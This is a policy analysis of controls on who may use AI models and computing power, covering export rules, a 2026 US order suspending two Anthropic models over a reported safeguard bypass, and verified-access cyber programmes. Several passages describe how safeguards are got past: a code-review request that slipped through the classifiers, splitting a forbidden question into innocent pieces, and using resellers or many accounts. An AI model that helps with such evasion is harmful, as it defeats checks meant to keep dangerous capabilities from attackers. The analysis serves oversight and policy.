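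A supplier can verify some claims about end use more easily than others. If a customer wants to test its own website for flaws, the supplier can ask it to place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. If a customer says another company has hired it to attack a system, the supplier can ask for the contract and call the client. Someone studying a flaw in public software such as Firefox has no client and needs nobody's permission. The supplier can check who this person is, but not whether they will report the flaw, sell it or use it.

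The timing problem from Sudan is also worse with AI models. A researcher may use a model to find a flaw, intending to report it, and decide a month later to sell it. By then the researcher no longer needs the model, and the supplier may never learn of the decision. There is also no physical object to look for, as there is with a chlorine cylinder.

A government could turn usage policies into law by applying the export rules' knowledge standard to AI companies, but this would probably catch very few attackers. In the earlier example of a filter for a million users, only about 1 in 100 flagged users was malicious. That is too low to count as the awareness of high probability that the standard requires, so the company could lawfully keep serving nearly everyone it flagged. A lower standard, such as reasonable suspicion, would catch more attackers, but companies might protect themselves by closing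 thousands of innocent people's accounts.

A knowledge standard could also discourage monitoring, since a company that looks closely at its customers' requests learns more and becomes liable for more. The export rules deal with this by forbidding self-blinding, which means deliberately avoiding such information. Self-blinding would be harder to distinguish from legitimate privacy protection at AI companies, because law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want a supplier that doesn't keep their requests.

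Resellers weaken end-use controls on AI models, as they do in the chip trade. CrowdStrike thought the attacker in South Korea had reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If DeepSeek had asked that reseller for an end-use statement, the reseller could truthfully have said that it sold access to AI models, without disclosing how its customers used them.

### End-use declarations for computing power

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a more formal check on large customers of companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power. The customer would declare its line of business, the work it intends to run and the regions where that work will run, and would acknowledge the forbidden uses. An independent auditor would then compare the declaration with business registers, annual reports and financial statements, preferably with help from people who know the country, and submit a standard form to BIS.

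This check could reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a small biology laboratory using far more computing power than its research seems to need. It is relatively unintrusive because the auditor relies mostly on public records and doesn't look at the customer's programs. But Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, meaning that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat it. The adversary could set up or buy a company whose business would explain the demand for computing power.

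That rating is the researchers' judgement, not a test result. The Sudan case makes it easy to believe, because a check on the declared use would have found a real and urgent need for chlorine. A declaration can show that a purpose is plausible, but a competent front company would also declare a plausible purpose.

They give a somewhat better rating, medium, to auditing how much computing power each customer receives. The cloud provider would estimate it from its logs and bills:

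total operations = peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

The amount of computation a customer uses is harder to fake, since the provider has to bill for it. A customer can still divide the work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The audit also measures only the amount of computation, so it doesn't show whether a customer is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

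Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. This seriously limits what controls on computing power can do about the misuse of unmodified models. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation, but someone else has already done it before an attacker sends the first request.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

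The US government adopted its largest end-use control on AI computing in November 2026. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they could not freely buy.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

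To give BIS clearer authority, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. If it became law, the act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. As a condition of some chip licences, BIS also required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026).

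Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence for chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence then. This later requirement addresses the weakness that Sudan exposed, because the duty doesn't end with a truthful statement at the time of sale.

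Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also describes a second part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.

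"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one.

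A company just below the limit could use about 760 H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format common in training. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that rate, they would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in the abandoned American rule on model weights. The limit would therefore seriously slow the training of a leading model, unless the company could rent from several unlinked data centres at once.

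### A use or a user?

BIS calls the new rule an end-use control, but the use it restricts is serving a particular kind of customer. The table shows how the rule would apply to hypothetical customers of a foreign data centre.

| Customer's headquarters | Computing power | Work | Licence needed under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Above the limit | Training a model to read medical scans | Yes |
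| China | Above the limit | Recommending products in an online shop | No |
| China | Below the limit | Writing malicious software | No |
| France | Above the limit | Writing malicious software | No |

Only the online shop's result depends on the kind of work being done. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they don't pose the same threat to national security. Purpose may also matter in applications, since officials review each one individually. Otherwise, the rule mainly controls users. Other laws, including the older catch-all rules, could still apply to the malicious software.

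This choice makes practical sense because a data centre can look up where a customer and its parent company are headquartered, although shell companies may hide the answer. It usually can't tell what thousands of chips are computing without inspecting the customer's work. As with other proxies, the drawback is that the rule covers harmless Chinese projects and misses harmful ones from elsewhere.

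The rule may well suit its stated purpose of stopping companies from countries such as China from using large amounts of American computing power in ways that could help those countries' armed forces and intelligence services. It would do very little to stop someone from misusing a finished model. A server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, but it has only about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the rule begins to apply. A customer of a hosted model doesn't need to rent any chips.

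## What happened when the United States put an export control on two general models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even if they only typed questions into a web page. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

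### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

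The order also said that its section on these reviews did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. The department relied on export law, so the requirement didn't strictly contradict the order, but other developers had reason to wonder how voluntary the reviews would be.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline for finishing the framework. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

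### The order of 12 June

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said officials then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they didn't describe.

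The letter arrived at 5:21 that evening. It was an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, so it bound only Anthropic and took effect at once. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a Russian intelligence officer, a Canadian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa, and many of Anthropic's own staff.

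Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address can suggest where a user is, unless the user disguises it, but it doesn't show nationality. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How serious was the bypass?

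David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

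The worry behind this is reasonable. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's would in effect have Mythos 5.

Anthropic denied that Amazon's researchers had found anything of the kind. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

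Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Fable 5's safeguards help explain why the two sides described the same event so differently. They include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set these to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, but also ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. A bypass can therefore defeat a safeguard without giving the user anything dangerous. The most serious kind of bypass, a universal jailbreak, opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had reported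 one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

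Anthropic is probably right about this bypass, based on the published evidence. A narrow bypass that yields routine results is little evidence of whether a universal one is close. But most of the test results come from Anthropic, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with.

Officials may also have had other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. An administration official gave Axios a simpler explanation, that no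 other company's model had reached Mythos's level. That is a coherent reason to control Mythos-level abilities, but a weak reason to act on a bypass that nobody has shown to unlock them.

### Access for approved customers

On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

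For four days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the safer one was not. This makes some sense because officials could approve a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but nobody can draw up such a list for a product meant for the general public.

OpenAI announced its own restricted release on the same day. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had received no licence requirement and described its restriction as voluntary. OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

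It is hard to judge how freely OpenAI agreed, because its main competitor had just lost a flagship product within a day of refusing a government request. One person familiar with the matter had already described the Anthropic order to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could use new models, with no law or process behind them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

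### The terms of the reversal

Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Citing Reuters, DW reports that Lutnick tied the decision to undertakings by Anthropic, one of which was to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

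- It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

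The first commitment is close to an option the executive order had offered four weeks earlier. Anthropic says the commitments partly continue nearly two years of joint testing with the government, so it is unclear how much the company conceded.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. If those tests were sound, somebody who tries the technique may still get the flaws from Opus 4.8, so the classifier probably added little security.

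A scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, may prove more useful. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first of these. Anthropic and the government had no such agreed standard when they had to decide whether the bypass justified a shutdown.

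### Why every foreign national?

The June letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A federal regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)) lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

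Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second citation odd, because the order covered nationals of every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it says that imposing a requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, is unprecedented.

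The government could answer that diversion can start anywhere. A Chinese intelligence service could work through a front company in Dubai or a student in Paris, so a licence requirement limited to people in China would be easy to evade. The second letter's reference to diversion risks is consistent with this argument. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need some such preventive justification, which again depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

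However, an American can pass on a model's answers as easily as a Parisian can. Axios also reports that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. Such blocks sometimes fail, as OpenAI found with Russian influence operators, but the order's additional burden still fell overwhelmingly on people with no connection to the countries in the rule.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The first legal ground isn't limited to military intelligence, so it might better support a worldwide control. But both grounds require some kind of export or transfer. Export law covers more than shipments. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American engineer in California gives a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague there, the law treats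 that as an export to Brazil.

Whether Anthropic does anything comparable when its model answers a question depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

Export control law applies most clearly to the model's weights, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

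A second possibility is that the model's answers count as technology, which the export rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit might qualify if it helped someone build controlled intrusion software, but an answer unrelated to any controlled item would not. Officials would then have to say which controlled items the answers concern, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter named none. Harvard Law Review adds that the order targeted the models themselves, before any such answer existed.

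The order cut off access to the running model. BIS had said in older opinions that remote use is not an export. It had also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because nothing has yet been revealed.

The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models, so access may eventually transfer much of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code its authors wrote. Yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object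 code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

That analogy seems persuasive, though distillation may copy a model's abilities more cheaply than reverse engineering recovers source code. The journal also suggests, less persuasively, that Anthropic could use an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. If users never receive the model, as critics of the order maintain, then Anthropic hasn't disseminated it.

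Other laws offered no easy substitute. The AI Diffusion Rule's list entry for model weights didn't cover hosted access, and the government wasn't enforcing it anyway. US sanctions on Russia restrict some cloud services, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling, and a bill without a Senate vote

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

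The suit ended after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal and links to a news report that the company had dropped the case. No court therefore ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and the government can still argue that it is. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

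Congress could settle much of the question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January. The last step The Lobby records is the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending at the end of June, and there are no reports of a Senate vote since.

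FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), published while the Anthropic order was in force, argues for the bill because BIS has no authority to require a licence when foreigners use controlled chips remotely. If that is true of chips, it is hard to argue that BIS already had the authority for models, which gives the order's critics some support. Still, a pending bill is only modest evidence of what an existing law means, because legislators sometimes restate a power to remove doubt about it.

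The bill would also require the secretary to tell congressional committees about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely economic effect. This requirement might not have changed much in June, since a letter to one company isn't a regulation.

### What the order could have prevented

The order relied on a power aimed at military intelligence and restricted access by nationality, which the company it applied to couldn't check. In practice, it blocked attackers and defenders at the same rate, which gives it a Targetedness Ratio of about 1 in Anderljung and Hazell's terms. It therefore did more good than harm only if misuse of the two models would have outweighed all their legitimate use.

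Passport checks would have made the order less disruptive but not necessarily better targeted, since an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team lost it.

The benefit also depends on what attackers could do instead. For flaws like those in Amazon's report, they could switch to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. But Anthropic and the administration both regarded Mythos 5's abilities as exceptional, so keeping those abilities from hostile users could be very valuable. The order would have achieved this only if someone had already broken through the safeguards or was about to.

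Nobody has published evidence that this was so, or figures on attacks before, during and after the shutdown. Even good figures might be of little use, because an attacker could have waited out the 18 days or used another model. The government may have stopped something serious, or it may have taken a useful product from hundreds of millions of people over a routine bug search. The public record fits the second account better, but most of it came from Anthropic.

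## What can know-your-customer rules do, and where do they fail?

In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. By October it was asking individuals who wanted its models for advanced security work to show a passport or another photo ID, and some also had to take a live selfie. OpenAI and Google also vet the users of their strongest cyber models. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades because the law requires them to help catch money launderers.

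### How banks do it

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her café. The bank identifies her from her documents and checks that she isn't on a government sanctions list. It then assesses the risk, which is usually low for a café. A trading company with owners in several countries would have to answer more questions. After the account opens, the bank monitors it. If she expected to take in £20,000 a month and £400,000 arrives from abroad, the bank's software flags the transfer and an employee investigates. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank reports the transfer to the authorities, usually without telling her.

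In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose the same method for AI models that design proteins and genomes. They argue that identity checks and monitoring should be used together, because an identity check can't detect a customer who turns to misuse later, and monitoring anonymous accounts doesn't reveal who misused the model.

The results against money laundering are discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze probably around 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole has an effect of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances, and that complying with the rules costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals.

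Both estimates are rough, since nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also leave out any crimes that people abandoned because a bank would have asked questions. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems still handle enormous volumes under these rules, but that shows only that honest customers can tolerate them.

A company hosting an AI model has a big advantage over a bank because it can see the work a customer is doing, while the bank sees only that money moved. But banks get many chances to notice a money launderer, who needs them month after month, while an attacker may need a model for only one night.

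### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

Feldman and colleagues start from the problem that no software can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be dangerous, and that comparing it with known pathogens misses designs that don't resemble them. They therefore propose a three-tier framework that puts less weight on what a model produces and more on who is using it.

The first tier controls who can use the model. A researcher applies through a university, company or hospital, which checks the researcher's identity and purpose and vouches for both to the model's host. The host keeps a list of trusted institutions and can demand more of them for more powerful models. Access to a small protein model might require only a light check, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions with proven oversight. People on US sanctions lists, or with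 convictions under biological weapons laws, get no access. Independent researchers can ask an institution to sponsor them, and if institutions refuse, the host can treat that as a warning.

In the second tier, the host screens the sequences that the model generates. If one resembles part of a pathogen, the host can withhold it while a person checks whether it fits the user's declared project. A user developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate something like a viral protein, but a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, would need to explain why they had generated one.

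The third tier checks for patterns over time, so several weak signals can together trigger a review. A human decides before the host suspends anyone.

The main penalty is loss of access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a model can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share lists of banned users, who could otherwise move to another platform.

Vouching is worth something only if the institution has something to lose, so this penalty is essential. But it would be hard to impose on a university with thousands of biologists, most of whom had never heard of the offender, and it gives administrators a reason to keep quiet about a colleague who worries them. The shared list has a similar problem, because one host's mistake could shut a researcher out everywhere.

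The framework needs no new law, so it is easy to try. But Feldman and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that few people outside research institutions need a tool that could design a pandemic virus. They contrast such tools with popular chatbots, which the general public can use legitimately. Software security falls somewhere in between, because many of the people who find flaws work alone.

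### Matching the check to the danger

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets stricter checks on users of more dangerous tools. It also distinguishes between users who download a model and users who only use it through an API. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, after interviewing developers, funders and other experts.

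| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
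| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

API users face less strict checks because the host can still monitor them and keep the safeguards in place. Several interviewees said that even counting each user's requests could reveal unusual behaviour.

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for using the tool, the user might join a video call or present government ID, and point to publications or other evidence that they belong to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the host would look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already run similar checks on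 customers who order risky sequences.

Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4. A general-purpose model is hard to classify because it might belong at level 4 for a few questions and at level 1 for nearly all others. Requiring a grant document from everyone who wants help with an essay would be unreasonable.

### Checking only when the answer is sensitive

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes classifying answers instead of models. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs for each. In biology, basic knowledge would be open to anyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might require ID, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system would check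 whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse or, in a doubtful case, answer and log the exchange more closely.

One aim of Wybitul's scheme is to stop people splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. An AI system will refuse to explain how to hide a virus from the immune system, but an attacker might get much of the same information by asking which features of viral proteins antibodies recognise, which is also a normal question for an immunology student. Under the scheme, the system would refuse this sort of question by default, so the attacker would need a credential as well as clever wording.

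Wybitul puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85 per cent of queries, based on Anthropic's usage data. For comparison, one set of safety filters wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent. The burden on users would be much greater in software, because programming is among the most common uses of these models and there is no clear line between ordinary debugging and looking for security flaws.

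The hardest part is sorting answers accurately. Filters that run alongside a model can do some of this, but they are often weaker than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggests concentrating each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the virology module from switching on would then lose the model's virology knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

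Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, which list ingredients as well as finished weapons, as evidence that experts can divide a danger into parts. This approach has limits, since chlorine is on none of the Schedules. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge in AI may likewise consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs. Knowledge of how to find software flaws appears to be an example.

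### Checks by companies that rent out chips

Cloud companies could also check who rents their computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes earlier proposals by Egan, Heim and others for the US government to require these checks for advanced AI development. Cloud companies would keep records, verify what customers told them and help enforce the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for halting dangerously large training runs that includes checks on buyers of computing power and a global registry of chips.

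Know-your-customer (KYC) rules work well for identifying companies that train leading models, because these companies are few, large and easy to identify, and they rent many chips for long periods. But someone who misuses a finished model doesn't train anything. Ansari points out that checks on model use have to handle a very large number of small requests, many of them generated automatically by other software. One person can also spread requests over many accounts. Monitoring individual requests is also more intrusive, because they reveal far more about a user than the rental of a thousand chips does.

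### What the companies run now

The companies' own programmes have moved quickly. OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify a wide range of defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

Individuals and organisations can apply to OpenAI's programme. Under the rules in force around June, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more broadly. Approved users get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or check whether a flaw is real, and a smaller group gets a special model for authorised attacks on test systems. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into a product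 for customers, and approval doesn't entitle them to zero data retention.

OpenAI reorganised the programme in August, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Verified users don't necessarily get every capability at once. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that when OpenAI released the model in September, it blocked the creation of exploits and said that trusted Daybreak users would get more advanced abilities later.

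Biologists have a separate and much narrower route. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. Their researchers then get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything weapons-related and keeps monitoring for abuse. This is fairly close to what BioTIER's middle set of questions calls for.

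Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with teams that test systems by attacking them | Authorised attacks, developing exploits | 75 |
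| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | The most severe techniques | 25 |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their work, and organisations also confirm certain security measures. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show a recognised accreditation, credit for a recently discovered flaw, or something similar. Those reviews are meant to take two weeks, but demand has slowed them. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no target time.

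Some uses stay forbidden in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay on. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse and have people review automated flags. People outside the programme can still use the public models to review code and patch known flaws.

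The programme also deals with the reseller problem better than a simple ban would. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses this access for clients. If its own staff run the model, clients may receive a finished report but may not send the model requests or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers do those things. A reseller like the one that apparently served the attacker in South Korea would be breaking the rules, but Anthropic would still have to detect the violation.

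Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September. The program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. On 30 September, Google said it was keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Selected defenders in Fairwind got Argon first, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that these defenders got it without its cyber safeguards and that other customers were to follow later.

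Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* still sets rules for its partners, but mostly through the contract. It allows reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised attack simulations, all for defence or academic research. Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation may give access only to its own security teams and must track what they do, so much of the monitoring is the partner's job. That seems reasonable for a national cyber agency, but it gives Google less protection against a careless or dishonest partner.

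Like banks, all three companies identify customers, sort them by risk and monitor what they do or require someone else to. Their programmes are weaker on a bank's fourth job, reporting customers to the authorities, and the companies have published much less about when they would do so. Anthropic promised in June to tell US officials quickly about patterns of misuse, and a few of the people whom Carter and Butchello consulted suggested linking monitoring to law enforcement. Without such a link, a customer caught by one company may simply move to a competitor.

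### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, a filter flagged 10,098 of a model's million users, of whom only 99 were malicious. Suppose the provider now asks each flagged user who they are and what they are working on, and that this check passes 95 per cent of the legitimate users and 10 per cent of the malicious ones. These rates, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| | Malicious users | Legitimate users |
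|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | 9,999 |
| Admitted after the check | 10 | 9,499 |
| Turned away | 89 | 500 |

The check reduces the share of malicious users from about 1 in 100 of those flagged to about 1 in 960 of those admitted. At $2 each, the ID checks would cost around $20,000, though reviewing people's work would cost much more.

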